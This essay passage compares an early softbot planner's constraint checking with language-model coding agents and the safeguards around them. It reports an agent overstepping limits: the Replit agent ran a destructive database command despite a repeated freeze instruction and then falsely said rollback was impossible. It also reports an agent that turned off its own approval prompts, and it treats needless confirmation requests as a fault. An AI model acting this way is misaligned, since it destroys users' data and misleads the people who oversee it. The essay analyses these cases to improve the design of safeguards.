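Rodney could run only the forty or so Unix commands that its builders had described. A language-model agent can run anything the shell accepts, including commands whose effects are unclear from their names. For example, "db:push" is a label for a script defined in the project's files, so the same command can do different things in different projects. A run-time rule that checks for rm would not detect it, and a planner could not work out whether it is reversible until somebody had described what it does.

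The language model was trained on a great deal of text about software, so it can often correctly predict the effects of an unfamiliar command, which Rodney could not. But it does not record the prediction in a form that another program can check, and nothing forces it to make one before it acts. By its own account, the Replit agent predicted that the command would be harmless because a report showed no pending changes.

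A program could find out what some commands do by testing them. It could run db:push on a copy of the database, compare the records before and after, and apply the dont-disturb formula to the two states, so nobody would need to describe the script in advance. This works only if the copy is faithful and the command affects nothing outside it. The request to Railway would have been hard to test this way because the backups were part of the hosting company's system.

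### Constraints in ordinary language

When Weld and Etzioni's planner finds a violation, it cannot add the action until it has repaired it. The line in replit.md was only text that the language model read along with everything else, so it could make a forbidden command less likely but could not rule it out. Repeating the instruction eleven times in capital letters may strengthen that effect, but the commands still run without a check.

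The agent also has to interpret a rule written in ordinary language. Under "no more changes", for example, it can still run a command that it believes will change nothing.

A user can ask a language-model agent for things that the disk domain cannot express, such as keeping anything she could not easily replace. The agent may well recognise that this includes her thesis. A designer could have the model propose which files to protect and have an ordinary program enforce that protection, but the user would still have to notice if the model left out a file.

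### Unknown facts

Rodney could mark a fact as unknown. In the Replit case, it would have been useful to mark two facts this way: whether the test and live versions shared a database, and whether a rollback would work. A softbot that had marked both as unknown would have had a reason to check them before acting, or at least not to report that recovery was impossible.

A language-model agent keeps its information as text, in which a guess can look the same as a command's output. The Replit agent's false claim that rollback would not work was itself harmful, because a user who believed it might have given up on data he could recover. It also undermines any safeguard that relies on the agent to report which of its actions are reversible. The backup system's documentation is a more reliable source, as Replit evidently concluded when it gave its agent access to that documentation.

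### Permission prompts

Most developers also rely on the user to approve risky actions. OpenAI runs its Codex agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment that by default has no network access and allows edits only in the current workspace. If a command cannot run inside the sandbox, the user can approve running it outside. The sandbox protects the rest of the machine, but the agent can still freely edit the project's own files, which are usually in the workspace.

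OpenAI tests whether agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard ask for confirmation when the confirmation policy requires it. GPT-5.4 scored 1.00 for financial transactions and high-stakes communication, and 0.94 for other actions. Developers can now adjust this policy for their own products. For example, a store might want a prompt before every purchase, while a testing laboratory might want almost none.

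In the same card, OpenAI also tracks unnecessary requests for confirmation, which it counts as a fault. Weld and Etzioni expected users to find a vigilant softbot extremely annoying. Frequent requests also reduce safety, since a person who has approved fifty harmless commands will probably not read the next one closely. A planner with a violation function could ask only when it found a real conflict with the user's constraints. Without a list of effects, an agent or its designer has to guess which commands to ask about, and will either ask too often or miss some.

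The setting that controls approval prompts also needs protection. In one case that Socket describes, Astra enabled every available action, turned off approval for each one, and then scheduled an automated task. If an agent can change that setting, even a user who reads every prompt may not be asked before a harmful action.
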